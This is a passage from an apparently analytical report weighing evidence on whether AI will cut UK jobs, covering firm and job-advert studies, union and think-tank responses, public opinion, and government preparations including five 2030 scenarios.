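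The figure is therefore self-reported by companies in selected industries that were already using AI, and is not a share of all British jobs. It would be implausible even if it applied only to the third or so of businesses that use AI. Eight per cent of the employees at 35 per cent of employers is about 850,000 jobs, or more if those employers are larger than average. Tax records show a fall of around 100,000, so other employers would have had to hire about 750,000 extra people during a year when vacancies were falling.

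The European Central Bank found a seemingly opposite effect in the euro area, where firms that had adopted AI were 4 per cent more likely to hire. But this figure compares the chance that a firm hires anyone at all, whereas the 8 per cent is a change in the number of staff. If half of the firms without AI were hiring, about 52 per cent of the adopters would be, and each might be recruiting one person or a hundred.

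Successful companies also tend both to hire and to buy new technology, so AI may not be the reason adopters hire more. The survey behind the 8 per cent may err in the other direction, because managers who have to explain job cuts may blame AI rather than admit that sales were poor. Both findings may well be accurate for the firms they covered, but neither is much use as a forecast for Britain.

### Hiring in the work most exposed to AI

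Other researchers compare jobs in which AI could do much of the work with jobs in which it could do little, before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They do not ask employers about AI.

Bouke Klein Teeselink, an economist at King's College London, compared firms with high and low exposure to AI, using millions of British job adverts and LinkedIn profiles from 2021 to 2025. He used existing ratings of which tasks AI could do in half the time a person needs. An occupation's exposure is the share of its tasks that AI could do that quickly, and a firm's exposure is the average across its staff. In an interview, *Bouke Klein Teeselink on AI, Automation, & the Future of Work* (Singh, 2026), he said that employment, hiring and pay had followed similar paths at both groups of firms until ChatGPT came out, and then gradually diverged.

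PoliticsHome reported that employment at the highly exposed firms fell by 4.5 per cent on average, and that almost all of the fall was in junior posts, which declined by 5.8 per cent. A firm would lose about the same share of its junior staff in a year if, as in Tomlinson's example, a fifth of them left and it replaced seven in ten of those who did.

The comparison accounts well for anything that hit all firms equally, such as a general fall in spending, but less well for anything that hit firms exposed to AI harder. The Bank of England raised interest rates from 0.1 per cent in December 2021 to 5.25 per cent in August 2023, and technology companies that had recruited heavily during the pandemic were cutting back at about the same time. Many of those companies are highly exposed to AI, so some of the 4.5 per cent could be due to the end of the pandemic hiring boom rather than AI.

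The minimum wage is a much weaker alternative explanation here. Klein Teeselink found the decline mainly in high-wage industries and occupations, where few people earn close to the minimum. In low-wage industries, exposed and unexposed firms behaved alike.

His own doubts are about why employers hired less. He said "this could all just reflect uncertainty", because a firm that does not know whether it will need people in a few years may stop hiring before AI has taken over any work. If he is right, some of the lost recruitment could come back once firms are surer of their needs, or it could become permanent displacement if AI proves as capable as they feared.

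Studies of job adverts find effects of a similar size. *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (2025) estimates that British postings in the second quarter of 2025 were 5.5 per cent lower than they would have been if hiring patterns from before ChatGPT had continued. That estimate would exaggerate the shortfall if the projection included the months after the pandemic, when employers were recruiting unusually fast. The paper also finds that the extra pay attached to AI-exposed tasks was about 12 per cent lower in 2023/24 than in 2017, though much of that decline could have happened before ChatGPT existed.

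Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey studied the same question in 39 countries, using hundreds of millions of job adverts. Postings fell by 6.1 per cent on average in occupations with many tasks exposed to AI, according to King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026). The wider set of countries makes a purely British cause, such as a payroll tax, less likely to explain the whole pattern, but interest rates rose in most rich countries at once and could have contributed.

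They also found that AI's effect on pay depends on which tasks it takes over. When it does the easy parts of a job, the remaining work requires more expertise and pay tends to rise, but when it does the hard parts, more people can do the job and pay tends to fall. Pay can therefore rise in one occupation and fall in another with the same exposure score, so the score alone is a crude way to predict who will lose out.

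Raw counts of job adverts show much larger falls, and people quote them more often. NDTV's *AI drives 38% decline in white collar jobs in UK, finds McKinsey* reported in 2025 that entry-level postings had fallen by almost a third since ChatGPT's release. Those postings include apprenticeships and junior jobs that need no degree, many of them in work that AI barely affects. The counts compare two dates without adjusting for the end of the hiring boom or the weak economy. The fall of almost a third is consistent with an AI effect of 5 or 6 per cent, in which case most of the fall has other causes.

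According to City AM's *Goldman*, Goldman Sachs similarly found that job openings had grown more slowly since late 2022 in industries more exposed to AI. Employment was furthest below its earlier trend in management consulting, advertising, software publishing and call centres. Across the whole workforce, however, the link between exposure to AI and jobs was very small.

Almost all of this evidence is about AI systems that are now out of date. The data from King's College London end in 2025, and AI agents have since become much better at paid freelance work. If firms adopt the newer systems as readily as the old ones, the effects in 2027 could be much larger than these estimates.

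### Are junior workers losing out more than everyone else?

Klein Teeselink's results suggest that they are, at least in exposed firms. Across the whole labour market the answer depends on the source.

British Progress' *How the WFH factor complicates the AI jobs story* compares recent hiring in the UK, the United States, Canada and Australia with 2019. The junior share of new hires is 8 to 11 percentage points lower, with entry-level hires down by 14 to 29 per cent and senior hires up by 5 to 21 per cent. By contrast, *A snapshot of entry level hiring in the UK* (2026), published on the government's website, finds that entry-level hiring fell about as much as other hiring. Overall hiring in April 2026 was 14 per cent lower than a year before, with declines in every industry it tracks. Some of the biggest declines were in roles where AI had improved the most, but senior hiring fell in those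 roles too.

The different starting points may explain part of the disagreement. If employers shifted towards senior staff between 2019 and 2022, the change would appear in a comparison with 2019 but not in one that begins with the downturn. Much of the shift would also have come before ChatGPT, which would weaken the case that AI caused it. The snapshot's averages across industries could also hide a problem confined to well-paid industries, where Klein Teeselink found it.

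Working from home is a rival explanation that fits the earlier date. Jobs that people can do from home are mostly done on a computer, as are many of the jobs AI can do, so a measure of AI exposure partly picks up remote work. New recruits are harder to train and supervise remotely, which gives firms a reason to prefer experienced people. But British firms exposed to AI did not diverge from unexposed ones until after ChatGPT's release, more than two years after the shift to working from home. Remote work could still have had a delayed effect, as firms realised it was permanent, but that requires an extra assumption.

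The Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS), a research institute, found that the share of young people not in education, employment or training rose by similar amounts among graduates and non-graduates entering the labour market. The IFS takes this as evidence against AI having a particular effect on graduate jobs, though it allows that AI could be holding back employment generally. The comparison is not decisive, because a graduate who cannot find an office job may take a shop job that would otherwise have gone to someone else. AI could then reduce the job prospects of people whose own work it can't do.

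### Taxes, wages and weak demand

Employers' National Insurance went up in April 2025, and the minimum wage has risen quickly for young workers. The National Institute of Economic and Social Research estimates that these changes and reforms to employment rights have together raised the real cost of hiring an entry-level worker by about 7 per cent (quoted in Spill's *Is AI behind youth unemployment?*). Higher hiring costs are a good explanation for the job losses in hospitality and retail, where pay is low and labour is a large part of costs.

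The fall in vacancies in the autumn of 2026 was concentrated in smaller businesses, some of which told the ONS that labour costs were holding back their recruitment. But 49 per cent of businesses with 250 or more staff use AI, compared with 28 per cent of those with fewer than ten. If AI were the main reason for the fall, large employers would probably account for more of it.

The rise in employer National Insurance cannot explain how the downturn began. The IFS notes that employment among older youths started to fall at the end of 2022, two years before the government announced the rise, and that employers are largely exempt from paying National Insurance for under-21s. ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022, but interest rates were also climbing then and the post-pandemic hiring surge was fading, so the timing fits all three explanations equally well.

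AI may also make it harder for young people to get the jobs that exist, because screening software can reject applicants who have no work experience. The Work Foundation's *First steps* reports a May 2026 survey of 1,001 British business leaders, in which 44 per cent had used AI or automated systems to screen applications. For entry-level jobs, 62 per cent gave priority to people who had worked before, rising to 79 per cent in medium-sized firms. The Work Foundation, too, warns against attributing weak hiring to AI alone.

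Higher labour costs and a slow economy probably account for most of the fall in hiring since 2024, especially in low-paid work. AI is a more convincing cause in well-paid office work, where the minimum wage has little effect and firms exposed to AI diverged from other firms at about the time expected if AI were responsible.

### From exposed firms to the whole country

Even a perfect comparison of firms exposed to AI with firms that are not would not settle Tomlinson's claim. It would measure the difference between the two groups, and that difference could be the same whether total employment rose or fell.

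Suppose a country has 1,000 workers in firms exposed to AI and 1,000 in other firms. A researcher finds that AI has reduced employment in the exposed firms by 4.5 percentage points relative to the others. Here are three ways that could have happened, with each change measured against a world without AI.

| | Exposed firms | Other firms | Net effect on jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaced workers find nothing | −45 | 0 | −45 |
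| Other firms take them on | −20 | +25 | +5 |
| Lower spending hurts everyone | −80 | −35 | −115 |

The researcher would report the same 4.5 points in all three cases, although Tomlinson would be right only in the second.

Comparing occupations has the same limitation. If translators lose work and electricians gain it, the gap between them widens whether or not the gain offsets the loss. Studies of existing firms also miss jobs at companies founded later, which supplied most of the net US job growth when computers spread. Job adverts are also an imprecise measure of hiring, because a company may post one advert for several positions or fill a position without advertising it.

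National totals combine these effects with everything else that changes employment. An AI effect of 60,000 jobs, or even 240,000, would be smaller than the margin of error on the household survey's annual change in employment. It would also be comparable to the gap of 195,000 between the survey and the tax records for employees over the same twelve months.

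## How unions, economists and commentators responded

Hardly anyone seems to have answered Tomlinson directly. The unions and think tanks that wrote about AI and jobs in 2026 were mostly responding to the Chancellor's lecture or continuing an argument that had begun more than a year earlier. Few of them disputed his view of the total number of jobs. The Trades Union Congress (TUC), a federation of 47 unions with 5.3 million members, agrees that new technology creates jobs as well as eliminating them, but it objects to who loses out.

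### Replies to the interview and the lecture

Nation.Cymru published the Conservatives' response alongside Tomlinson's remarks. Sir Mel Stride, the shadow chancellor, said Reeves "would rather point the finger at Brexit" than admit that the government's choices had damaged the economy. The quotation is not about AI or jobs. The article mentions fears of job losses but quotes nobody who disagreed with the minister.

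The Morning Star, a socialist daily, was more hostile. It summarised Tomlinson as claiming that new technologies change the nature of work "but not the amount of it". This overstated his claim, because he had acknowledged that the amount could change too. The paper was fairer in remarking that he had not said where the new opportunities would be.

Reeves's lecture drew longer replies, including *The Good, the Bad and the Unrealistic*, Giles Wilkes's review for the Institute for Government, a think tank. The review didn't mention Tomlinson. Wilkes welcomed Reeves's ambition about AI, since so many politicians dwell on its risks. Of those who responded, he comes closest to thinking that ministers were too cautious, because he objected that Reeves promised too much protection. He considered it unrealistic to aim every part of an AI strategy at giving people a share of the gains, and asked readers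 to imagine a Labour politician of the early 2000s promising the same about the internet. He argued that voters have come to expect compensation for any change, and that a government that tries to cushion every "tremor and wobble" will slow innovation.

Wilkes also thought that recent unemployment figures showed a government cannot have higher pay, more job security and rising employment all at once. If he is right, Reeves's protections make Tomlinson's prediction less likely to come true, because employers who find it costly to dismiss people are slower to hire workers another company turned away. Reeves had argued nearly the reverse in her lecture. She said the economy she inherited had made it risky for workers to change jobs, which left skills in the wrong places, and she promised limits on the non-compete clauses that stop people from joining a rival firm. Both effects probably exist,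 but with so few vacancies at the time, a shortage of people willing to move was not the main difficulty.

The Resolution Foundation, where Tomlinson once worked, welcomed the Chancellor's focus on growth. On AI in general, the foundation says on its *Technology* page that the gains and losses from new technology are often unevenly spread and that nobody yet knows how large the disruption will be. This position neither supports nor contradicts the minister. A month before the lecture, its chief executive, Ruth Curtice, had complained of hyperbole about AI in both directions.

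*Does Rachel Reeves know anything about AI?* (2026), published in the conservative magazine The Spectator, made almost the opposite complaint to the unions'. It asked why the number of civil servants was still rising if AI was so useful. The state's administrative staff, whose work AI ought to be good at, had grown by 5,410, or 1 per cent, in the year to September. The magazine also doubted that AI needed public money when private investors were supplying so much, and argued that high energy prices would leave Britain with neither a chemicals industry nor an AI industry.

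The civil service figure supports Tomlinson's case because it shows a large employer that has promised to adopt AI and kept hiring. That hiring may not last. In *The challenge of AI*, Bev Laidlaw (2026), president of the civil service union PCS, said recent workforce plans had linked AI to significant savings, and feared that these would turn into job losses.

### What the unions asked for

Keir Starmer, then Prime Minister, had offered a similar reassurance in January 2025, saying AI would change jobs rather than eliminate them. LabourList's *AI* (2025) reports that within hours two of the unions that fund the Labour Party replied that workers must have a say in how employers use AI. Sharon Graham, general secretary of Unite, said that changes to working conditions had already left some of her members feeling "alienated and demotivated". Unison, which represents public service workers, wanted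 AI to improve services without cutting jobs, according to Workplace Journal's *AI must be used to enhance public services, not replace workers* (2025).

By 2026 the demands were more specific, and the most widely shared was for a law requiring employers to consult staff before they bring in AI. In its evidence to the Business and Trade Committee, the TUC asked the government to extend collective bargaining rights to new technology. It also wanted employers to assess how an AI system would affect staff, and to keep a person in charge of high-risk decisions. The Communication Workers Union (CWU) proposed a motion on AI and "worker voice" that the TUC's 2026 congress passed unanimously, according to CWU Eastern No5 Branch's *CWU Tech / UTAW* (2026). *Employees must have a say before AI is introduced to workplaces* (Martin Shipton, 2026) describes a similar report that the Welsh TUC published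 in November after a workshop with 20 union representatives.

The TUC's reasoning is partly practical, since people who do a job know which tasks matter and where software is likely to go wrong. It thinks AI has yet to deliver the promised productivity gains largely because employers leave those people out. It cites a Microsoft report that found higher productivity where workers had a say in the design of AI. This is fairly weak evidence for a plausible argument, because Microsoft sells AI to employers and a well-run company may both consult its staff and get more out of its software.

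If the argument is right, consultation would help Reeves get the fast adoption she wants. But staff with a real say could also refuse adoption, and some of the protection the unions hope for depends on their being able to. Union bargaining would leave out most workers, because only 22 per cent of UK employees belong to a union, according to the union GMB (2026). The think tank IPPR (2026) proposes requiring employers to consult workers as well as unions, which would partly avoid this problem. Half of the workers it surveyed said they had no say in decisions about AI.

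Unions also want workers to share in the gains from AI, which the TUC calls a "digital dividend". The TUC fears that AI will move income from wages to profits, as in the OBR's displacement scenario. It cites a European study that found labour's share of income had fallen in areas with more AI patents, though the result may not hold in places that use AI but don't invent it. The TUC's proposals include giving worker-elected directors a third of board seats at companies with more than 250 employees, taxing wealth, and taxing capital gains at the same rates as income. IPPR proposes a levy to fund retraining and worker representation. Most of these measures would redistribute income rather than preserve jobs, which makes sense if job losses are not the main danger.

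Mike Clancy, who leads Prospect, a union for engineers, scientists and other specialists, asked in January for a national workforce plan so that cutting graduate jobs now does not leave the country short of experienced people later (Bectu, *Government appoints Mike Clancy to new AI and future of work panel*, 2026). A company that stops training juniors saves money straight away and can hope to hire experienced staff from its rivals in ten years, but there will be nobody to hire if its rivals do the same.

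This makes Tomlinson's example look worse. When a company recruits seven people instead of ten, the other three may find work elsewhere, but the profession still has three fewer people learning it. Employment figures would not show this loss for years. By then AI may also be doing the senior work, which would prevent a shortage but would hardly help the people Clancy represents.

The government later made Clancy co-chair of an alliance to support people starting their careers. In Morning Star's *Labour’s AI support package lacks ‘concrete action,’ unions say*, the TUC's Kate Bell called the measures announced at the same time "tentative first steps" and asked for legal rights over how employers introduce AI.

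Retraining is the demand most relevant to the three unhired workers, who need skills that another employer wants. In a speech a month before the interview, the TUC's general secretary, Paul Nowak (2026), suggested an allowance for adults who go back to education, training subsidies for displaced workers, temporary wage subsidies and more generous unemployment insurance. In *Is The UK Jobs Market Ready For AI's 'Transitionary Shocks'?*, Carsten Jung, an economist at IPPR, explained to Vickers why income support is needed. Someone who leaves a job to retrain loses all their pay, and British unemployment benefit is the third lowest in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. People therefore have good reason to stay in a declining occupation until their employer dismisses them.

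The unions differ in their views on AI. Laidlaw wrote that employers should never use technology to justify redundancies, and a CWU inquiry into the technology industry warns of a world of work "made worse in every way by AI". Bell, by contrast, said most working people are not against AI. A ban on AI redundancies would protect people who already have jobs, but it would not help Tomlinson's three and might make employers even more reluctant to recruit.

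### Public expectations

The public is more pessimistic than the TUC about the total number of jobs. In the April survey for King's College London, 57 per cent of people thought AI would eliminate more jobs than it created, according to HRreview's *Public fears AI job losses as entry-level roles come under pressure*. This is nearly the opposite of Tomlinson's claim. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) reports that half expected the effect to be worse than a normal recession and one in five expected civil unrest. Nearly six in ten agreed with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years.

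About Manchester's *TUC calls for step change in UK approach to AI* describes an earlier Survation poll in which just over half of respondents were concerned about what AI and other new technologies would do to their own jobs. The most common fear was losing the job or having to accept worse terms.

Most respondents have no special knowledge of what AI will do, so their answers are not evidence about it. IPPR's survey instead asked workers about their experience, and one in 25 said they had already lost a job because of AI. If that were true of everyone in work, about 1.4 million people would have lost a job this way, as many as the UK's redundancies from all causes in three ordinary years. Some respondents may be freelancers who lost clients, whom redundancy figures don't count. Others probably blamed AI for a decision their employer made for different reasons, or repeated the reason the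 employer gave.

### Who loses if the total holds up

The lump of labour fallacy is economists' name for the mistaken assumption that there is a fixed amount of work, so a machine that does some of it must leave less for people. The TUC told MPs that it accepts that this assumption is wrong, and that a "rapid collapse" in employment is unlikely. But it asked when the new jobs would appear, how good they would be and who could get them, and it expected young people, women and some regions to suffer most.

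Others made the same objection with particular people in mind. Jung told Vickers that things "might eventually be OK" but that the transition could be "quite brutal for some people". Lord Knight, a former employment minister, worried about middle-aged workers who lose hope of retraining. Tomlinson's claim is compatible with these concerns but doesn't address them, and even a correct forecast of total jobs would not do so.

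Wilkes made the toughest argument on the government's side, that innovation always has losers and that compensating all of them would reduce growth too much. He was criticising Reeves when he wrote this, and she could hardly adopt his argument after promising that working people would not lose out. She replied instead that the government would watch the labour market closely and equip people to move. That is an answer in principle, but it depends on help reaching people before their savings run out.

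Another reply is that critics are worried about the wrong people. British Progress' *Are we worrying about the wrong workers?* uses official survey data up to March 2026, which show that occupations exposed to AI added a small number of jobs, while employment fell in those that should be safer from automation. That fits the losses in shops and restaurants, where labour costs are a likelier cause than AI.

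The figures are also consistent with the finding from King's College London that exposed firms shrank relative to others. Accountants who lose jobs at a bank may find them at a manufacturer, and an occupation can grow, but more slowly than it would have without AI. The figures are good evidence that employment among office workers had not yet collapsed.

### What the forecast leaves out

The most damaging objection to Tomlinson's first ground is that the OBR did not estimate how many jobs AI would eliminate or create, but his critics seem to have largely missed it. The TUC came closest, by citing the OBR's warning in March that advanced technologies could reduce workers' share of income and shrink the tax base. The unions were therefore citing the risks around the same OBR central forecast that Tomlinson relied on.

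In *The Consequences Of Inaction On AI-Driven Job Loss Are Coming Into View*, Roa Powell (2026) of IPPR expects reliable figures on job losses only when the disruption is well under way. She accepts that AI's ability to do a task is a poor guide to whether an employer will scrap the job. IPPR's own scenarios range from no jobs lost to eight million.

If nobody can estimate the effect, the OBR had a reasonable excuse for leaving it out. Minouche Shafik, an economist on the Prime Minister's Council of Economic Advisers, offered further support in June. She said at Chatham House, a foreign affairs think tank, that AI's effect was not yet visible in labour market statistics, and called some of the alarm "probably disproportionate". HRreview's *Labour market yet to show major AI impact on jobs* reports that she accused people in the industry of "talking their book", a City phrase for promoting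 investments one already owns.

She has a point about incentives, but they can also lead people to play down job losses. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the AI chips, has said that people will lose their jobs to someone who uses AI rather than to AI itself. The government wants the fastest AI adoption in the G7, so it also has a reason to reassure people. Amodei's forecast could be right even if it helps his company.

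Shafik added that AI was not yet producing big productivity gains. This makes it less likely that AI has already caused large job losses, since employers still need about as many workers if output per worker has hardly changed. It also weakens Tomlinson's third ground, which relies on those gains to pay for new jobs.

She was "deeply sceptical" of a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, because she did not expect work to run out and thought that working gave people a sense of purpose. Her argument hardly applies to what the TUC and IPPR wanted, which was money for people between jobs or retraining. Their proposals assume there will be jobs to go to.

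### Whether the industrial revolution is the right comparison

Nowak used Tomlinson's precedent too, but drew a different lesson from it. Responding to IPPR's report in May, he said people often invoke the industrial revolution "casually", although it brought fifty years of stagnant wages and soaring profits before the labour movement won workers a share. His account is too confident, because economic historians still dispute how deep the stagnation was and why it ended. But he is right that the number of jobs is not enough to judge whether workers did well.

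According to Nowak's speech, the Technology Secretary, Liz Kendall, had already compared the coming effects of technology with the industrial upheaval of the 1980s in late January, and promised that this time the government would not leave communities behind. Employment fell in the early 1980s and had still not recovered five years later. If Kendall's comparison is the better one, Tomlinson's prediction could fail over the period he was talking about.

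Powell argues that if AI is powerful enough to transform the economy, it is powerful enough to disrupt the labour market, so ministers who call it an industrial revolution can't stay silent about job losses. This doesn't quite follow, because a technology can raise output by helping people do more instead of replacing them. But the government has also presented AI as a way to slim down the state, and suggested that 62 per cent of the most junior civil servants' work could be automated. Powell asks why private employers would not draw the same conclusion about their own junior staff.

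IPPR's exposure estimates also suggest that the comparison gets weaker as AI improves. IPPR judged that about 11 per cent of UK tasks were exposed to the AI of early 2024, and that this would rise to 59 per cent once companies connected AI to their systems and let it work by itself. Jung told Vickers that AI agents, which can complete a series of tasks with little supervision, had brought that second stage closer than he expected.

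Shafik replied that only a fairly small proportion of jobs could be fully automated. British Progress similarly argues that one needs extreme assumptions to conclude that AI can easily replace office workers, because a job is more than a collection of separate tasks. The TUC explains in its evidence that a job with only a few core tasks, such as driving a lorry, is relatively easy to automate, whereas a solicitor also has to look after clients, exercise judgement and plan, most of which contract-drafting software does not do.

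This is a good argument against expecting whole professions to disappear soon. But it is a weaker argument against the case Tomlinson described, in which a company still needs solicitors, only seven instead of ten.

### Whether ministers had a plan

In April, *Acceleration is not a strategy* (Roa Powell and Jung, 2026) accused European governments, including Britain's, of putting far more effort into speeding up AI than into directing it. It accepted that faster adoption was part of the answer, but argued that businesses would mostly achieve that themselves, whereas efforts to redistribute the benefits "have been lacking entirely". This slightly overstates the case, because the Sovereign AI Fund was about to give the state a small stake in British AI companies.

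In her own article, Powell wrote that this matters for Britain in particular because the industries that pay the most tax, such as finance and professional services, are among the most exposed to AI, while the companies likely to profit from it are mostly abroad. If AI displaced many workers, the government would have less revenue just as more people needed support. She suggested preparing a tax on the leading AI companies in case they kept most of the profits, and a rise in corporation tax in case the gains spread to every business that used AI.

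Other critics wanted different plans. In *The government must act now to ensure the AI transition benefits everybody*, Sasjkia Otto, a researcher at the Fabian Society, a Labour-affiliated think tank, called for changes to tax, social security and training. GMB warned that unless industrial and skills policy did more to help workers, employers would cut more unionised jobs or move them abroad. The Labour MP Allison Gardner pointed out to Vickers that the law strictly limits firing people and rehiring them on worse terms, but places no such limit on replacing them with an algorithm. She suggested making employers justify replacing workers in this way.

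Reeves had anticipated some of this. She told her audience that leadership meant facing the risks openly without "waiting for perfect certainty", and offered training and the AI Economics Institute as the start of a plan. Wilkes remarked that setting up an institute for something does not ensure that it happens.

In September, *UK draws up contingency plan for 'unprecedented' AI job losses* (Saskia Koopman, 2026) reported that the government was preparing for such losses, which made it harder to accuse ministers of ignoring the problem. The planning is sensible but fits poorly with Tomlinson's confidence in March. Two days after that report, the AI minister asked for a middle way between "boomerism" and "doomerism" (Politics Home, *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister*, 2026).

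Powell conceded the government's best defence, which is that it could not realistically make major changes to spending before the larger effects of AI had arrived. But she warned that by then it would be too late to start designing a response. Working out in advance how a new tax or benefit would operate requires little spending, and the work would still be useful if Tomlinson turned out to be right.

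## How the government has studied and prepared for job losses

Seven weeks before Tomlinson's interview, the government published a review of the evidence on AI and jobs. The review left open whether AI would create as many jobs as it eliminated, and listed the number of new jobs among the questions still to be answered. Tomlinson may be right, but he was much more certain than the government's own analysts. Ministers who have spoken about AI and jobs since then have mostly sounded less certain than he did.

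### What the government knew in March

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published the review, *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market*, on 28 January 2026. The review cites an International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimate that about 70 per cent of UK workers have jobs containing tasks that AI could do or help with, compared with about 60 per cent in the United States.

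The IMF divides these exposed jobs by "complementarity", which depends on how much responsibility a job carries, how much it involves dealing with people and how serious a mistake would be. Software could do much of a judge's reading and drafting, but few people would want it to pass sentence unsupervised. In Britain 35 per cent of workers have exposed jobs that are protected in this way. Another 32 per cent, about 11 million people, have exposed jobs without this protection.

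Eleven million people work in the more vulnerable jobs, but that is not a forecast of how many will lose them. Their share of the workforce is no larger than the average for advanced economies. Britain also has a larger share of workers in the protected jobs, 35 per cent against an average of 26, which is mildly encouraging for Tomlinson's case. However, DSIT warned that researchers had done little to check exposure scores against what later happened to jobs.

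The evidence on hiring was no clearer. Klein Teeselink's study of job adverts found a steeper fall in occupations more exposed to AI from about seven months after ChatGPT's release, but according to the assessment, adverts were back to their original level after about 20 months. That recovery would be surprising if software had permanently replaced the workers. The consultancy McKinsey found that adverts fell by 38 per cent between 2022 and 2025 in highly exposed occupations. They also fell by 21 per cent in occupations with little exposure, so more than half of the larger fall probably had nothing to do with AI. In Denmark, workplaces that adopted AI showed no change in how fast they created or cut jobs.

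DSIT concluded that the evidence did not yet clearly answer many of the questions that mattered most for policy. It wanted to establish whether AI was causing the changes in hiring, how many new jobs might offset the losses and how quickly workers could move into them. Predicting the net effect on jobs would require the same information.

Official doubts predate January 2026. Vickers points out that in the government's AI plan of January 2025, the entrepreneur Matt Clifford expected AI to replace some jobs and create "an unknown number" of others. Later that year the employment minister, Diana Johnson, told Parliament that the Department for Work and Pensions had made no current assessment of AI's potential impact on employment, and that the government was planning for a range of outcomes. Vickers suspected that this awkward wording concealed work that ministers feared would alarm voters.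 An unnamed Whitehall source told him that officials had commissioned several pieces of research, "none of it for external consumption". If so, Tomlinson may have had better evidence than the public, but he mentioned none and relied on a published forecast.

Labour's Lord Pitkeathley mentioned the 8 per cent net loss in the House of Lords on 25 February. According to Hansard, he said the government did not appear to have tested a scenario in which AI displaces workers much faster than it creates jobs, and asked whether it was time to do so. Lord Leong, answering for the government, didn't say whether anyone had run such a test or would. He said ministers were "planning for all possible outcomes", and pointed to training for 10 million workers and to the AI and the Future of Work Unit, a cross-government team that DSIT had announced in January.

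Leong told peers that the unit "monitors labour market impacts in real time". Four weeks earlier, DSIT had said that it intended to do this monitoring and that the measures were still under development. When another peer pressed him about graduates, Leong accepted that AI would replace some work but said that "new jobs will be created". Unlike Tomlinson, who made a similar argument three weeks later, Leong did not say there would be as many new jobs as old ones.

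The investment minister, Lord Stockwood, had by then suggested a form of basic income for people whose work AI takes over. The idea doesn't contradict Tomlinson, because people need money while they retrain. But a regular payment would be an expensive way to cover a few weeks between jobs, so Stockwood presumably thinks some people could be out of work for a long time.

### The June summit and the AI Economics Institute

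On 8 June the government held an AI Adoption Summit at the Science Museum in London. In her speech there, Chancellor Rachel Reeves said she was not "naive" about people's concerns and promised to manage the transition carefully. She also cited an OECD estimate that AI could raise the UK's productivity growth by 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points over the next ten years.

This estimate is hard to reconcile with Tomlinson's argument, which relied on an OBR forecast that assumes AI adds only 0.2 points a year. If the effect is two to six times as large, AI could displace far more workers than the OBR had reason to allow for, or create far more demand for them. In either case, the OBR's employment figure would not apply to the economy Reeves was hoping for.

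Reeves used the summit to launch the AI Economics Institute she had promised in the Mais lecture. It belongs jointly to the Treasury and DSIT and has absorbed the Future of Work Unit. In its launch paper, the AI Economics Institute (2026) says its two tasks are to gather evidence on AI's current effects on the economy and to model its possible future effects. Government departments still make the policy decisions.

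Its chair, Simon Johnson, oversees the government's research on AI and jobs. He is a Nobel Prize-winning economist at MIT and a former chief economist of the IMF. He co-wrote *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, about the handloom weavers whose pay collapsed while employment in the cotton industry grew, and has argued that the industrial revolution offers workers little reassurance.

The AI Economics Institute (2026) also published a prospectus listing the questions it wants to answer. These include how effects on individual firms and workers add up to an effect on the whole economy, and how much the answer depends on assumptions about customer demand and workers moving between jobs. The institute notes that existing models rely on untested assumptions of this kind, and that the range of plausible outcomes is wide. The Treasury's institute was therefore treating the effect on total jobs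 as an open question less than three months after a Treasury minister had said AI would not reduce them.

Better data could narrow the range. More than 20 large companies, including BT, Accenture and EDF, have agreed to share information on how they use AI at work, and LinkedIn has already supplied the Future of Work Unit with data on jobs and skills. But the companies that volunteer may well be those with the least to hide. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft have signed a joint statement committing them to share "insights" about how people use AI, which could mean much less than giving access to their records.

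Tax records could be more valuable. If researchers knew which employers had adopted AI, they could follow those employers' payrolls for years and see whether any job cuts came before or after the employer adopted AI. So far the institute has said only that it will explore with the tax authority and the ONS what data they could make available.

The Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) from 8 July shows that the institute was still new. The Labour MP Justin Madders said little information had come out about the Future of Work Unit since a press release in January, and asked how many people worked there. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, did not have a number. He said staff in DSIT and the Treasury were working on it and that the institute was recruiting.

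Narayan mentioned one significant publication based on data from private companies, probably *A snapshot of entry level hiring in the UK*, which found that junior hiring had fallen about as much as other hiring. He described it as the basis for his statement to the committee a few minutes earlier that the UK showed "no signs of net job loss" from AI and no systematic pattern by age. The snapshot supports the point about age, but it can't support the one about net losses because comparing junior with senior hiring doesn't show how many people employers would have hired without AI.

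### Five scenarios for 2030

On 15 June, a week after the summit, officials published *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which came much closer to the test that Pitkeathley had requested. It describes five ways AI could develop by the end of the decade. The Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which supports the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote it with DSIT and the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests AI models. Its cover carries the disclaimer that it is "not a statement of policy".

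GO-Science scored each scenario for labour displacement on a scale from 1, where AI mostly helps workers and creates many new roles, to 5, where it mostly replaces workers.

| Scenario | AI's abilities by 2030 | Displacement score | Effect on jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Better than people at a minority of mental tasks | 1 | Losses mainly in junior, routine work, sometimes only through reduced hiring. Few new roles |
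| Open Frontier | Better than people at a minority of mental tasks | 3 | Significant layoffs in technology, finance and professional services. Most people find other work, often for much less pay |
| Augmented Growth | As good as most people at most mental tasks | 2 | Unemployment stable, with many new roles and faster growth in real wages |
| Transformation Economy | As good as most people at most mental tasks | 4 | Unemployment at recession levels. Only half of displaced workers find new jobs |
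| Take-Off | Better than experts at virtually all mental tasks | 5 | Unemployment above recession levels. Only half of displaced workers find new jobs |

Tomlinson's claim clearly holds in the Augmented Growth scenario and clearly fails in Transformation Economy and Take-Off. In Slow Burn, any net loss would probably be small. Open Frontier is harder to judge, and GO-Science itself calls that scenario's net effect on employment in the 2030s ambiguous.

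GO-Science designed the scenarios to stretch policymakers' thinking and did not estimate how likely any of them was, so they do not imply a 40 per cent chance that the Treasury's claim is wrong. It also left out any UK government response, so that departments could test their own plans against each scenario. The worst outcomes therefore describe what might happen if ministers did nothing.

Even so, they are much worse than the OBR's displacement scenario, in which unemployment settles at 5.5 per cent. GO-Science gives no figure for "recession-era levels", but unemployment peaked at 8.4 per cent after the financial crisis. In 2030 that rate would mean about 1.5 million more unemployed people than the OBR forecast in October. The large shifts begin in 2029 in both scenarios, within the five years Tomlinson was talking about.

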